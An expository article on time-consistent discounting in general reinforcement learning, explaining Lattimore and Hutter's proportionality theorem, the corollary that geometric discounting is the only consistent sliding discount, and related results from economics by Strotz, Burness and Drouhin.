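# Which discount functions make general reinforcement learning agents time-consistent

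## How an agent weighs rewards over time

Time inconsistency is a change of plan that no new information explains. A smoker decides on Friday to quit after the weekend. By Monday the smoker has learned nothing new, yet quitting next week now looks better than quitting today. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, took such resolutions as everyday signs of a general problem, which is that people who are free to reconsider will usually drop the plan they judge best today.

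An agent may abandon its plans because of discounting, the practice of weighting a reward according to when it arrives, usually less the later it comes. For example, a smoker may give Monday's comfort one weight on Friday and a different weight when Monday arrives. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards, the sum of an endless stream of rewards may be infinite. Discounting is the usual way to keep that sum finite so that plans can be compared. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) asked which discount functions make an agent keep to its plans in every environment it could meet.

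### Samuelson's discounted utility model

The economists' standard account of choice over time goes back to a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, set it out, a person at time $t$ values a stream of consumption $c_t, \dots, c_T$ at

$$U_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} D(k)\,u(c_{t+k}), \qquad D(k) = \left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^k .$$

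Here $u$ is the well-being that a period's consumption yields, $D(k)$ is the weight on well-being $k$ periods away, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. If $\rho$ is 0.25, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, falling by a fifth with each period of delay. Computer scientists call this geometric discounting, and economists call it exponential discounting.

Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson wanted to measure utility and brought in choices over time only as a means to that end. Economists adopted the model anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the familiar formula for compound interest.

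Lattimore and Hutter start from a looser version, in which the weights can follow any curve that depends only on the delay. The two restrictions that matter most for their work are that the pleasure of a meal tonight cannot depend on what the person ate yesterday, and that the curve cannot change as the person grows older. They remove the first by changing how they describe the world, and the second by changing how they describe the discount.

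### Histories, environments and policies

At each time step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1, together with an observation $o_t$. The record of everything up to that point is the history

$$h_{<t} = a_1 r_1 o_1 \, a_2 r_2 o_2 \cdots a_{t-1} r_{t-1} o_{t-1}.$$

An environment is a probability distribution $\mu(r_t o_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ over the next reward and observation, given the history and the latest action. For convenience, Lattimore and Hutter assume that the history and action determine the reward, so only the observations are random. A policy $\pi$ is a map from histories to actions.

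A policy specifies an action for every history that could arise, so it already includes the agent's responses to good and bad news. An agent that plans to carry an umbrella if rain is forecast, and carries one when it is, has followed its policy. Here, an agent changes its plan only when it reaches a history and prefers a different action from the one it had chosen for that history.

Reinforcement learning is called general when the environment is history-based, meaning that the next state and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. In the field's usual model, the Markov decision process, they depend only on the current state and action. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate history dependence with a diner who chooses pizza or Chinese food every evening. Pizza is worth 1.0, or 0.7 if the diner also had it the night before, and Chinese food is worth 0.8, or 0.5 if repeated, so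 the diner does better each night by switching. Samuelson's model cannot represent this if $u$ depends only on tonight's meal. Samuelson recognised this weakness, remarking that the wine he drank yesterday affects how he trades wine against milk today.

One could again model this diner's choices as a small Markov decision process by making last night's meal the state. The history-based setting doesn't require redefining the state this way, and it also covers worlds in which no short summary of the past is enough. Lattimore and Hutter still formally call it a Markov decision process by treating each whole history as a state, which means that no state ever repeats.

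### Discount vectors and the value of a policy

Lattimore and Hutter let the agent weigh future rewards differently at each age $k$, the time step at which it is choosing. They do this partly for realism, because no single discount curve describes both children, who plan a few months ahead, and adults, who think about retirement. The agent's weights at age $k$ form a discount vector $d^k = (d^k_1, d^k_2, d^k_3, \dots)$, where each entry $d^k_t$ is between 0 and 1 and is the weight the agent gives to the reward received at time $t$. These vectors are the columns of the discount matrix $D$, one for each age.

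Now suppose the agent stands at history $h_{<t}$ and means to follow policy $\pi$ from there. Write $R^\pi(h_{<t})_i$ for the reward it can expect at time $i$. The value of the policy under a discount vector $d$ is the weighted sum of these expected rewards:

$$V^\pi_d(h_{<t}) = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} R^\pi(h_{<t})_i \, d_i .$$

The sum starts at $t$ because the agent cannot change earlier rewards. For the same reason, the entries of $d^k$ for dates before $k$ never affect a decision and can take any values.

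Give the diner weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for the first three evenings and zero for the rest. Pizza every night yields 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7, for a value of 1.525. Pizza, Chinese, pizza yields 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, for a value of 1.65, so the diner should alternate. Halve all the weights and the two values become 0.7625 and 0.825, which leaves alternation ahead by the same proportion. This holds for any positive constant $\alpha$, since the constant comes out of the sum:

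$$V^\pi_{\alpha d}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} R^\pi(h_{<t})_i \, \alpha d_i = \alpha\, V^\pi_d(h_{<t}).$$

If one policy has a higher value than another under $d$, it also has a higher value under $\alpha d$. The agent's preferences therefore depend only on the ratios between the weights, not on their absolute size.

Under geometric discounting with factor $\gamma$, an agent at time $k$ that counts delay from the present puts weight $\gamma^{t-k}$ on the reward at time $t$, while one that counts from the start of its life puts weight $\gamma^t$ on it. The second set of weights is the first multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so by scale invariance the two agents rank every pair of policies the same way. Samuelson noticed this in 1937, observing in a passage Fievet quotes that his individual would spend identically whether discounting from the beginning of the period or from the current moment.

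### Time-distance and calendar date

For most other curves, counting from the present and counting from a fixed date give different results. Strotz gave the example of drinking champagne next September 26. The weight he gives that pleasure may depend on how far off the day is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. A weight based on distance will change, and probably rise, as the day approaches, while a weight based on the date will stay the same. Earlier theorists overlooked this distinction because they treated the present as a fixed point, which makes the two kinds of weighting impossible to tell apart.

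A discount matrix can express either kind of weighting. If only the calendar date matters, every age uses the same list of weights, so $d^k_t = d_t$ whatever $k$ may be. If only distance matters, the same curve moves along with the agent, and the discount is called sliding:

$$d^k_t = d^1_{t-k+1} \quad \text{for all } t \ge k .$$

Under a sliding discount, an agent at time 5 gives a reward two steps ahead the same weight that it gave at time 1 to a reward two steps ahead. Samuelson's discount is sliding, and so are most of the curves that psychologists and economists have fitted to human choices.

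Several works on general reinforcement learning attach the weights to dates instead. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, allows any list of such weights with a finite sum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$ that does not depend on the current time step, and describes this as time-consistent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies the term to the weights themselves, extending its results from geometric discounting to "time-consistent discount sequences". Lattimore and Hutter's matrix includes both these lists and the sliding curves as special cases, along with the schemes in between.

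The smoker example shows how a sliding discount can make an agent abandon its plan. Let step 1 be the weekend, step 2 Monday and step 3 Tuesday. Suppose, using invented numbers, that smoking on Monday brings a reward of 0.6 that day, while quitting brings nothing on Monday and a reward of 1 on Tuesday. Let the sliding weights be 1 for the present step, 1/2 for each of the next two, and zero after that. At the weekend, smoking on Monday is worth 0.3 and quitting is worth 0.5, so the smoker plans to quit. On Monday, smoking is worth the full 0.6 and quitting is still worth 0.5, so the smoker does not quit.

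This reversal can also happen without a sliding curve. Frederick and colleagues point out that a person who discounts geometrically at every age can still be inconsistent if the rate changes with age. Suppose the smoker uses a factor of 0.9 per step at the weekend and 0.5 on Monday. At the weekend, smoking is worth 0.54 and quitting 0.81, so the smoker prefers to quit. On Monday the values are 0.6 and 0.5, so the smoker prefers to smoke. Neither column of the matrix shows a problem on its own, because consistency depends on how the columns relate to each other.

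Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, names the properties that fail in the two cases. Preferences are time-invariant if they depend only on delays measured from the moment of choice, which a sliding discount guarantees. They are stationary if, at a given moment of choice, postponing two dated payments by the same amount never changes which one the person prefers. The smoker with the sliding curve has preferences that are time-invariant but not stationary. The smoker whose rate changes has stationary preferences at each age, but they are not time-invariant. Halevy proves that any two of time invariance, stationarity and time consistency imply the third. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, extend this to streams of consumption, with preferences that may depend on the history, and stress that an agent can be time-consistent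 without being time-invariant.

Some evidence suggests that people fail in both ways. Halevy asked university students to choose between a payment and another, usually slightly larger, a week later, and gave them the same choice again after four or five weeks. More than half were time-consistent. Of those who were not, about half had stationary preferences, so a fixed curve sliding forward cannot explain their reversals. The experiment covered only small sums and first-year students, but it suggests that a model with one curve for life does not fully describe how people weigh rewards over time.

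### When a best policy exists

Talk of the plan that is "best" at a given age presupposes that there is one, and in an endless environment there may not be. Lattimore and Hutter secure it with two assumptions. The sets of actions and observations are finite, with rewards between 0 and 1 as before. And the far future must stop mattering: for every age $k$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\; \sup_{\pi}\; \sum_{h_{<t}} P(h_{<t}\mid \pi)\, V^\pi_{d^k}(h_{<t}) = 0 ,$$

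where $P(h_{<t}\mid\pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to the history $h_{<t}$. The inner sum is the weighted reward that $\pi$ can still expect from time $t$ onwards. The supremum takes the policy with the most left to collect, and even that amount has to shrink to nothing as $t$ grows.

Discount weights with a finite sum are admissible in every environment. No reward exceeds 1, so the discounted reward from time $t$ onward is at most $d^k_t + d^k_{t+1} + \cdots$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows, whatever the agent does. Geometric weights have a finite sum, but hyperbolic weights, $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ with $\kappa$ a positive constant, and equal weights on all rewards forever do not. These are admissible only in environments where rewards shrink fast enough, under every policy, for the remaining discounted reward to go to zero.

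*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an earlier version of the same research, required only that the remainder vanish for each policy taken separately, which is too weak to guarantee that a best policy exists. For example, an agent might give every reward a weight of 1 and, at each step $t$, either wait, which earns nothing, or end the game by collecting $1 - 2^{-t}$. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. Any policy that collects at some point does worse than one that waits a step longer, and waiting forever earns zero, so no policy is best. The 2011 condition still holds, because each policy has nothing left to expect after some date. The later condition, which takes the supremum over policies, rules this environment out because at every date some policy still has almost a full unit to come.

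The stronger condition allows a short proof that an optimal policy exists. Two policies count as close if they first differ at a late date. Because there are finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many ways to behave up to any given date. The space of policies is therefore compact, meaning that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the space. The vanishing tail ensures that close policies have nearly equal values, so value is a continuous function of the policy. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so some policy is optimal.

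### Time consistency defined

A discount matrix $D$ is time-consistent if, in every environment, for all ages $k$ and $j$ and every history $h_{<t}$ with $t \ge \max(k, j)$, exactly the same policies maximise $V^\pi_{d^k}(h_{<t})$ and $V^\pi_{d^j}(h_{<t})$.

The condition on $t$ comes from the 2011 version; the journal article omits it from the wording, though its proofs follow it. Without this condition, the definition would be too strict. At time 3 the agent can no longer affect the rewards of times 1 and 2, so it may give them any weights, and a difference from the weights it gave them at time 1 would never change its actions. The comparison of whole sets of best policies comes from the journal article. It ensures that breaking a tie differently at different times doesn't count as a disagreement.

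Lattimore and Hutter require a consistent agent to agree with its later selves in every environment. This is demanding because an inconsistent agent may never change its plans if its environment never makes it choose between rewards at two times whose relative weight its selves disagree on. The requirement makes consistency a property of the discount function alone, so a designer can check it without knowing which environment the agent will face. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount function is consistent exactly when each later self's weights are proportional to the first self's on all rewards still to come.

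An agent with a time-inconsistent discount function can behave in several ways. With a precommitted policy, the agent chooses the policy that is best under its first discount vector and follows it without revision. With a naive policy, which Lattimore and Hutter call the mixed policy, the agent starts the plan that is best under its current discount vector at each age, expecting to finish it. A sophisticated policy is an equilibrium among the agent's selves at different ages, in which no self can gain by changing its own action, given what later selves will do.

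## The condition for time consistency and its proof

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a discount matrix $D$ is time-consistent if and only if, for every age $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k > 0$ with

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k .$$

As a time-consistent agent ages, it may multiply the weights of all remaining rewards by a common factor, but the ratio between any two weights must stay the same. If the agent at time 1 gives a reward at time 8 twice the weight of a reward at time 12, it must do the same at every time up to 8.

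Suppose the first self gives times 1 to 4 the weights 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. A self at time 2 that gives times 2 to 4 the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 meets the condition, with $\alpha_2 = 5/3$. One with weights 0.06, 0.03 and 0.015 also meets it, with $\alpha_2 = 0.1$, and makes the same choices despite its much smaller weights. A self at time 2 that shifts the first self's weights one step later, to 1, 0.6 and 0.3, fails because it weights time 3 at 0.6 of time 2, whereas the first self weights it at half. If every self uses the same weights shifted to its own starting time, the condition holds only when the weights are geometric.

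The condition compares each later self only with the first, but it also implies that the weights of any two later selves, at times $j$ and $k$, are proportional to each other. Both sets of weights are proportional to the first self's, so the proportionality holds from the later of the two times onwards, with constant $\alpha_k/\alpha_j$.

### Why proportional weights are enough

Scale invariance does all the work in this direction. Take any environment, any two ages $j$ and $k$, and any history $h_{<t}$ that neither self has already passed, so that $t \ge \max(j,k)$. Every reward still to come falls at time $t$ or later, where the weights at age $k$ are $\alpha_k$ times the first self's. For every policy $\pi$,

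$$V^\pi_{d^k}(h_{<t}) = \alpha_k V^\pi_{d^1}(h_{<t}) .$$

The same holds for age $j$ with $\alpha_j$ in place of $\alpha_k$. Both selves therefore rank policies by the first self's weights, so they have the same set of best policies. The argument does not depend on how the environment produces its rewards, so it covers random and history-dependent environments.

The constant $\alpha_k$ must be positive. If it were zero, the self at time $k$ would be indifferent between all policies and might follow any of them.

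Some designs satisfy the condition by construction. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) uses a single list of weights for the agent's whole life and, at each age, divides the list by the entry for that age. The present therefore always has weight 1, and the ratios between the weights never change.

### Why nothing else will do

To prove the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter build a very small environment in which only the agent's choice at time $k$ matters. One option gives a reward of $r$ at time $t_1$, and the other gives a reward of 1 at time $t_2$, where $k \le t_1 < t_2$. All other rewards are zero. A self with weights $d$ values the early reward at $r\,d_{t_1}$ and the late one at $d_{t_2}$. Because the rewards stop after $t_2$, a best policy exists for every discount vector, including those whose weights have an infinite sum.

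Now suppose that $D$ is time-consistent. The proof first shows that the selves at times 1 and $k$ give positive weight to the same dates from $k$ onwards. If they did not, there could be a date $t \ge k$ to which the self at time 1 gives positive weight and the self at time $k$ gives zero weight. Suppose one path has a reward of 1 at time $t$ only and the other has no reward. The self at time $k$ values both paths at zero, so both are best for it. The self at time 1 values them at $d^1_t$ and zero, so only the path with the reward is best for it. The two sets of best policies differ, which contradicts time consistency. The opposite case follows by exchanging the two selves.

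This step relies on a tie, which is arguably a weak form of disagreement, but in most cases we can replace it with a strict one. If the self at time $k$ cares about some other date $s$, suppose the alternative path gives a small reward $\varepsilon$ at time $s$. The self at $k$ then strictly prefers $\varepsilon$, while the first self still prefers the reward of 1, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough that $\varepsilon d^1_s < d^1_t$. The argument needs a tie only when one of the two selves gives no weight to anything from time $k$ on.

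It remains to show that the weights are proportional. If both selves give zero weight to every date from $k$ onwards, any positive $\alpha_k$ will do. Otherwise let $t_1$ be the first date from $k$ onwards with positive weight, and let $\alpha = d^k_{t_1}/d^1_{t_1}$. If the later weights are not $\alpha$ times the first self's throughout, there is a date $t_2$ where they differ. It cannot be $t_1$, where they agree by construction, or a date where both weights are zero, so it comes after $t_1$ and both selves give it positive weight. It follows that

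$$\frac{d^1_{t_2}}{d^1_{t_1}} \neq \frac{d^k_{t_2}}{d^k_{t_1}} .$$

Each of these ratios is a threshold. A self prefers the early reward when $r\,d_{t_1} > d_{t_2}$, which is to say when $r$ exceeds its ratio $d_{t_2}/d_{t_1}$. Two selves with different thresholds will disagree about any $r$ that lies between them, so Lattimore and Hutter take the midpoint:

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d^1_{t_2}}{d^1_{t_1}} + \frac{d^k_{t_2}}{d^k_{t_1}}\right).$$

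Of the first self and the self at time $k$, the one with the lower threshold prefers the early reward and the other prefers to wait. They therefore disagree about what to do at time $k$, which contradicts the assumption that $D$ is time-consistent. So the weights must be proportional, and $\alpha$ is the constant $\alpha_k$ of the theorem.

The published proof contains a few minor errors. Its last line has the two preferences reversed, so the self with the lower threshold appears to prefer the late reward. In an earlier line, in the step about ties, $d^k$ should be $d^1$.

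The midpoint can also fall outside the allowed reward range of 0 to 1. Both thresholds are ratios of weights, and they stay below 1 when weights fall with time, as they usually do, but the definition of a discount vector does not require this. With thresholds of 2 and 4, for example, the midpoint is 3. Dividing both rewards by 3 brings them into range, giving a choice between 1 at $t_1$ and 1/3 at $t_2$. The late reward is then worth two thirds of the early one to the self with threshold 2, which takes the early reward, and four thirds to the self with threshold 4, which waits.

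Lattimore and Hutter gave a different proof in 2011. They chose two rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, that make the first self indifferent, so that $r_1 d^1_{t_1} = r_2 d^1_{t_2}$. A consistent later self must then be indifferent too, so $r_1 d^k_{t_1} = r_2 d^k_{t_2}$. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the ratio of the weights at $t_1$ and $t_2$ is the same for both selves. Repeating this for overlapping pairs of dates links all the weights by a single constant. This proof is shorter than the journal proof. However, it relies on indifference throughout, while the 2011 definition compared only the policies that the agent would pick after breaking ties by an arbitrary rule. The journal proof produces two selves that would act differently, and it works for an interval of rewards rather than one exact value.

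### An agent that resets its discount factor

Consider an agent that discounts geometrically at every age but changes its discount factor. At time 1 it applies $\gamma = 0.9$ to all future rewards, and at time 2 it switches to $\gamma = 0.5$. At time 2 it must choose between an immediate reward of 0.7 and a reward of 1 at time 3.

| | Weight on time 2 | Weight on time 3 | Value of 0.7 at time 2 | Value of 1 at time 3 | Preferred option |
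|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self at time 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.81 | wait |
| Self at time 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | take 0.7 |

The first self plans to wait and the second does not. To satisfy the theorem, $\alpha_2$ would have to equal both $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, to match the weights on time 2, and $0.5/0.81$, or about 0.62, to match those on time 3, which is impossible. The thresholds are 0.9 and 0.5, and the proof would use their midpoint, 0.7, as the reward. A reward of 0.6 reproduces the case of the smoker whose discount factor dropped on Monday, where each curve was also geometric.

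An agent can be consistent even if its impatience varies over time. Suppose the first self had expected the drop and had weighted times 1, 2 and 3 at 1, 0.9 and 0.45. It would have valued the two options at 0.63 and 0.45 and planned to take the 0.7, as the second self does. A self can discount the step from time 2 to time 3 by any factor, as long as every earlier self discounts that step by the same factor.

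### What "in every environment" means

Time consistency must hold in every environment, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out for a discount matrix. The proof shows that every time-inconsistent matrix has a counterexample in a deterministic environment with a single decision between two options. Allowing random or history-dependent environments therefore does not make the condition stricter.

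A discount matrix that fails the condition may still cause no reversal in a given environment. The agent that resets its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 reverses its plan only if the early reward is between 0.5 and 0.9. If the early reward is 0.4, both selves wait, and if it is 0.95, both take it. The further apart the two thresholds are, the more choices lead to a reversal.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, tested a simulated agent that knew its environment exactly and planned by sampling possible futures. At each step the agent could collect a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move along a six-step path that paid nothing until a final reward of 1,000. With geometric discounting, at ten values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 1, the agent never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier. Hyperbolic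 weights fail the theorem's condition for every positive $\kappa$, but of the eleven values tested between 1 and 3, only $\kappa = 1.8$ led the agent to abandon its plans. At that value, it never set out along the path, because at every step it planned to take the 4 first and set out at the next step.

These results do not reliably measure how often reversals occur. Lamont and colleagues compared each action only with the plan from the step before, so they could have missed conflicts with older plans. The behaviour at $\kappa = 1.8$ also does not fit their published formula. By that formula, setting out at once is worth $1000/(1+5\times1.8) = 100$, while taking the 4 first is worth $4 + 1000/(1+6\times1.8)$, or about 89. Either the code used a different discount curve or the approximate planner made a persistent error.

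### The same condition for consumption plans

Economists had found a version of this condition decades earlier, for people who decide how fast to spend their savings. Let $f(t,k)$ be the weight that a person planning at date $k$ puts on well-being at date $t$. Burness (1976), in *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making*, showed that someone who is free to plan afresh at every date will keep to the original plan exactly when the weight splits into two factors:

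$$f(t,k) = \alpha(k)\,\beta(t) .$$

This is the theorem's condition in different notation. The factor $\beta(t)$ is the list of weights that all the selves share, and $\alpha(k)$ is the scale that each self may choose. Lattimore and Hutter do not cite Burness, and Drouhin (2019) remarks in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* that the result has received very little attention.

Burness applied it to people who do not know how long they will live. Suppose a newborn has a 90% chance of reaching 60, a 60% chance of reaching 80 and a 30% chance of reaching 90. If the risk of death is the only reason to discount, the newborn's weights on ages 80 and 90 are 0.6 and 0.3. At 60, the person divides both by 0.9, which gives about 0.67 and 0.33. Both weights have risen, but the second is still half the first. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves that such a person can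 be consistent whatever the pattern of mortality, provided that any further discounting for delay alone is exponential.

The split into two factors also leaves room for curves that look hyperbolic. Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, uses the weight

$$f(t,k) = \left(\frac{1+ak}{1+at}\right)^b ,$$

a close relative of power discounting. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, a planner at date 0 puts weights of 1/4 and 1/16 on dates 1 and 3, and a planner at date 1 puts 1 and 1/4 on them. Both count date 3 at a quarter of date 1. The weights fall steeply at first and slowly later, as hyperbolic weights do, but the steep part stays at the same dates and does not follow the planner around.

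Drouhin proves a more general result, in which tastes may change as well as weights. At date $k$ a consumer with some capital plans how much to consume at every moment up to a final date $T$, so as to maximise

$$\int_k^T v\big(c(t),\,t,\,k\big)\,dt .$$

The function $v$ is the well-being that consumption $c(t)$ yields at date $t$, as judged from date $k$. Drouhin assumes that $v$ is smooth, that more consumption is always better, and that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Capital earns a constant rate of interest. There is no uncertainty, a deliberate choice that stops news from being the cause of a change of plan. The consumer is consistent if, for every interest rate and every starting capital, a plan made later agrees with the rest of the plan made earlier. Drouhin proves that this happens exactly when

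$$v(c,t,k) = \alpha(k)\,w(c,t) + g(t,k) .$$

The last term does not involve consumption, so it cannot affect any decision. The rest is a common function $w$ whose scale may vary with the decision date. If $w(c,t)$ is a fixed utility multiplied by a weight $\beta(t)$, this reduces to Burness's condition.

The proof examines how steeply planned consumption rises or falls. Along the best plan, the benefit of a little extra consumption must decline over time at exactly the interest rate $i$, since otherwise the consumer could gain by moving some spending to another date. This fixes the slope of the plan:

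$$\dot c(t) = \frac{i - \Theta(c,t,k)}{\sigma(c,t,k)} .$$

Here $\Theta$ is the rate at which that extra benefit falls as the date gets later, with consumption held fixed, and $\sigma$ is the proportional rate at which it falls as consumption rises. Plans made at different dates can agree only if they have the same slope at every interest rate. Drouhin tries interest rates of 0 and 1, for which the slopes are $-\Theta/\sigma$ and $(1-\Theta)/\sigma$. These differ by $1/\sigma$, so if neither slope depends on the decision date $k$, then neither $\sigma$ nor $\Theta$ does. Together, $\sigma$ and $\Theta$ determine how the benefit of extra consumption varies with the amount consumed and its date, so the decision date can only multiply that benefit by a factor $\alpha(k)$ that doesn't depend on either.

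Conversely, if $v$ has the required form, the earlier and later plans have the same slope. Both use up exactly the remaining capital, so they must also have the same level.

The two interest rates serve the same purpose as Lattimore and Hutter's two-option environment, since in both proofs a few simple tests are enough to detect every failure of time consistency. But neither theorem is a special case of the other. Drouhin's consumer never chooses between two fixed rewards, and yesterday's consumption affects today's well-being only through the money left to spend. Lattimore and Hutter allow any dependence on the past, but they work in discrete time. They expect their proof to carry over to continuous time almost unchanged, provided the model includes environments that change only at whole-number times, with constant rewards in between.

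## Why geometric discounting is the only consistent sliding discount

Under the proportionality theorem, the first self's discount weights can be anything, but every later self's weights must be proportional to them. A sliding discount also determines the later selves' weights, because each self applies the first self's curve starting from its own present. Lattimore and Hutter show that these two requirements are compatible only when the curve is geometric.

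The proof compares the selves at times 1 and 2. Because the discount is sliding, the self at time 2 gives a reward at time $t+1$ the weight that the first self gives a reward at time $t$:

$$d^2_{t+1} = d^1_t .$$

Because the discount is also time-consistent, the weights of the self at time 2 are a fixed multiple of the first self's weights on the same dates:

$$d^2_{t+1} = \alpha_2\, d^1_{t+1} .$$

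The left-hand sides are identical, so $\alpha_2 d^1_{t+1} = d^1_t$. Dividing by $\alpha_2$, which is positive, and writing $\gamma$ for $1/\alpha_2$ gives

$$d^1_{t+1} = \gamma\, d^1_t , \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d^1_t = \gamma^{t-1} d^1_1 .$$

Each weight is the one before it times $\gamma$, which is geometric discounting.

Suppose that at time 1 an agent gives times 1 and 2 the weights 1 and 0.6. With a sliding discount, at time 2 it gives times 2 and 3 those same weights. For the two weightings to agree, the agent at time 1 must weigh time 3 at 0.6 of time 2, which is 0.36. By the same reasoning, it must give time 4 a weight of 0.216, and so on. The first two weights therefore determine all the others.

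The argument uses only the first two selves, but if they agree, all the others do too. If the curve is geometric, the self at time $k$ puts weight $\gamma^{t-k} d^1_1$ on time $t$. This is the first self's weight divided by $\gamma^{k-1}$, so the theorem's condition holds with $\alpha_k = 1/\gamma^{k-1}$.

### Strotz's derivation

Strotz had reached the same conclusion in 1955 by studying how a person spends a fixed stock of goods. The stock is $K(0)$, it earns no interest, and the person must use it up by date $T$. Time is continuous and nothing is uncertain. A person planning at date $\tau$ chooses the rate of consumption $C(t)$ to maximise

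$$\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt ,$$

where $u$ is the well-being from consumption at date $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends only on the delay, with $\lambda(0) = 1$. Past consumption is beyond the person's control, so only the dates from $\tau$ onwards matter.

Consider the plan made at date 0. With no interest to earn, the best plan makes a little extra consumption worth the same at every date. If $u_C(t)$ is the well-being from a little extra consumption at date $t$, then $\lambda(t)\,u_C(t)$ must be constant along the plan. The weight must therefore fall at the same proportional rate at which $u_C$ rises:

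$$\frac{\lambda'(t)}{\lambda(t)} = -\frac{u_C'(t)}{u_C(t)} .$$

At a later date $\tau'$ the person plans again. The condition is the same except that delays now count from $\tau'$:

$$\frac{\lambda'(t-\tau')}{\lambda(t-\tau')} = -\frac{u_C'(t)}{u_C(t)} .$$

If the person keeps to the original plan, consumption at each remaining date is the same in both equations, so the right-hand sides are equal. The left-hand sides must then be equal too, for every $\tau'$ up to $t$. Setting $\tau' = t$ gives

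$$\frac{\lambda'(t)}{\lambda(t)} = \frac{\lambda'(0)}{\lambda(0)} .$$

The weight therefore falls at the same proportional rate at every delay, and only curves of the form $\lambda(t) = k^t$ do this. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

A version with three dates shows the change of plan. Suppose that well-being is the logarithm of consumption, so the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. With a stock of 84 units and sliding weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, the person plans to consume 42, 21 and 21. At the second date 42 units remain, but the weights on the last two dates are now 1 and 1/2, so the person consumes 28 instead of the planned 21, leaving 14. With geometric weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the person plans to consume 48, 24 and 12. At the second date 36 units remain, and weights of 1 and 1/2 divide them into 24 and 12, as planned.

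### What the two proofs assume

Strotz's derivation assumes a smooth discount curve, consumption that the person can divide as finely as they like, and diminishing benefits from each extra unit. Under these assumptions, any curve that is not geometric leads to inconsistent choices in a single spending problem, because even a slight difference in the weights makes the person shift a little consumption. An agent choosing between two fixed rewards may not react to a slight difference, so Lattimore and Hutter have to consider every environment, but they don't need to assume a smooth curve or any particular relationship between consumption and well-being.

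Strotz also sketched a more general argument, closer to Lattimore and Hutter's. In it, well-being may depend on past and future consumption in any way, and there may be any constraints, provided that the planning date only shifts the discount curve. Strotz argued that the shifted curve must then be a positive multiple of the original. For a shift of length $\Delta$, the multiple is $k^{-\Delta}$. When the shift is one step, this is the $\alpha_2 = 1/\gamma$ of the discrete proof. Strotz only briefly justified why the shifted curve must be a multiple, but Lattimore and Hutter prove this step in discrete time using a choice between two rewards.

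The two results also restrict different things. Strotz let well-being depend on the calendar date as well as on consumption, so his result requires only the part of the weight that depends on delay to be geometric. For example, a person may discount by a factor of 0.9 a month and still count champagne double in the month of their birthday. Three months before the birthday, the combined weights for the current month and the next three are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 1.458. These weights are not geometric, but the person is consistent because the doubling stays attached to the same month.

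Drouhin goes further and calls the exponential form in Strotz's result "a mathematical artefact". The weight $k^{t-\tau}$ equals $k^{-\tau}$ times $k^t$. The factor $k^{-\tau}$ multiplies everything the person could consume, so it has no effect on the plan. The factor $k^t$ depends only on the date, so it can become part of $u$, which leaves nothing that depends on delay. Lattimore and Hutter's corollary avoids this ambiguity because their sliding condition applies to the whole weight on each reward. In their setting a birthday would instead affect the size of the reward, since the environment may depend on how many steps have passed.

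### Scale and the extreme values of the discount factor

The corollary leaves the first weight, $d^1_1$, free because scale does not matter. For the same reason, Lattimore and Hutter can write geometric discounting as $d^k_t = \gamma^t$, although that form is not sliding by their definition.

If the first weight is zero, the recurrence makes every other weight zero. An agent with a sliding discount is therefore inconsistent if it ignores the present reward but values later ones. An agent that gives no weight to anything is trivially consistent, because all of its selves regard every policy as best. The journal article allows this case, while the 2011 version by Lattimore and Hutter excludes it by requiring each self to give positive weight to some reward still to come.

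With $\gamma = 1$, all rewards count equally, so every self has the same weights and the selves agree. However, this discount is admissible only in environments where rewards shrink fast enough. For example, it is admissible if the reward at step $t$ never exceeds $2^{-t}$, because at most $2^{-t+1}$ then remains to be collected from step $t$ onwards. It is not admissible if the environment can give a reward of 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter credit Legg and Hutter with the idea of leaving discounting to the environment in this way. Equal weights cause no difficulty for Strotz's consumer, who has a finite horizon.

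A discount factor $\gamma$ above 1 would make later rewards count for more, but the weights would still be proportional across ages, so the agent would not change its plans. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such factors because they require every weight to lie between 0 and 1, and geometric growth eventually passes any bound. If the first weight is 0.001 and $\gamma = 1.1$, the weight passes 1 at time 74. Strotz's derivation, which covers a finite period, does not rule out factors above 1.

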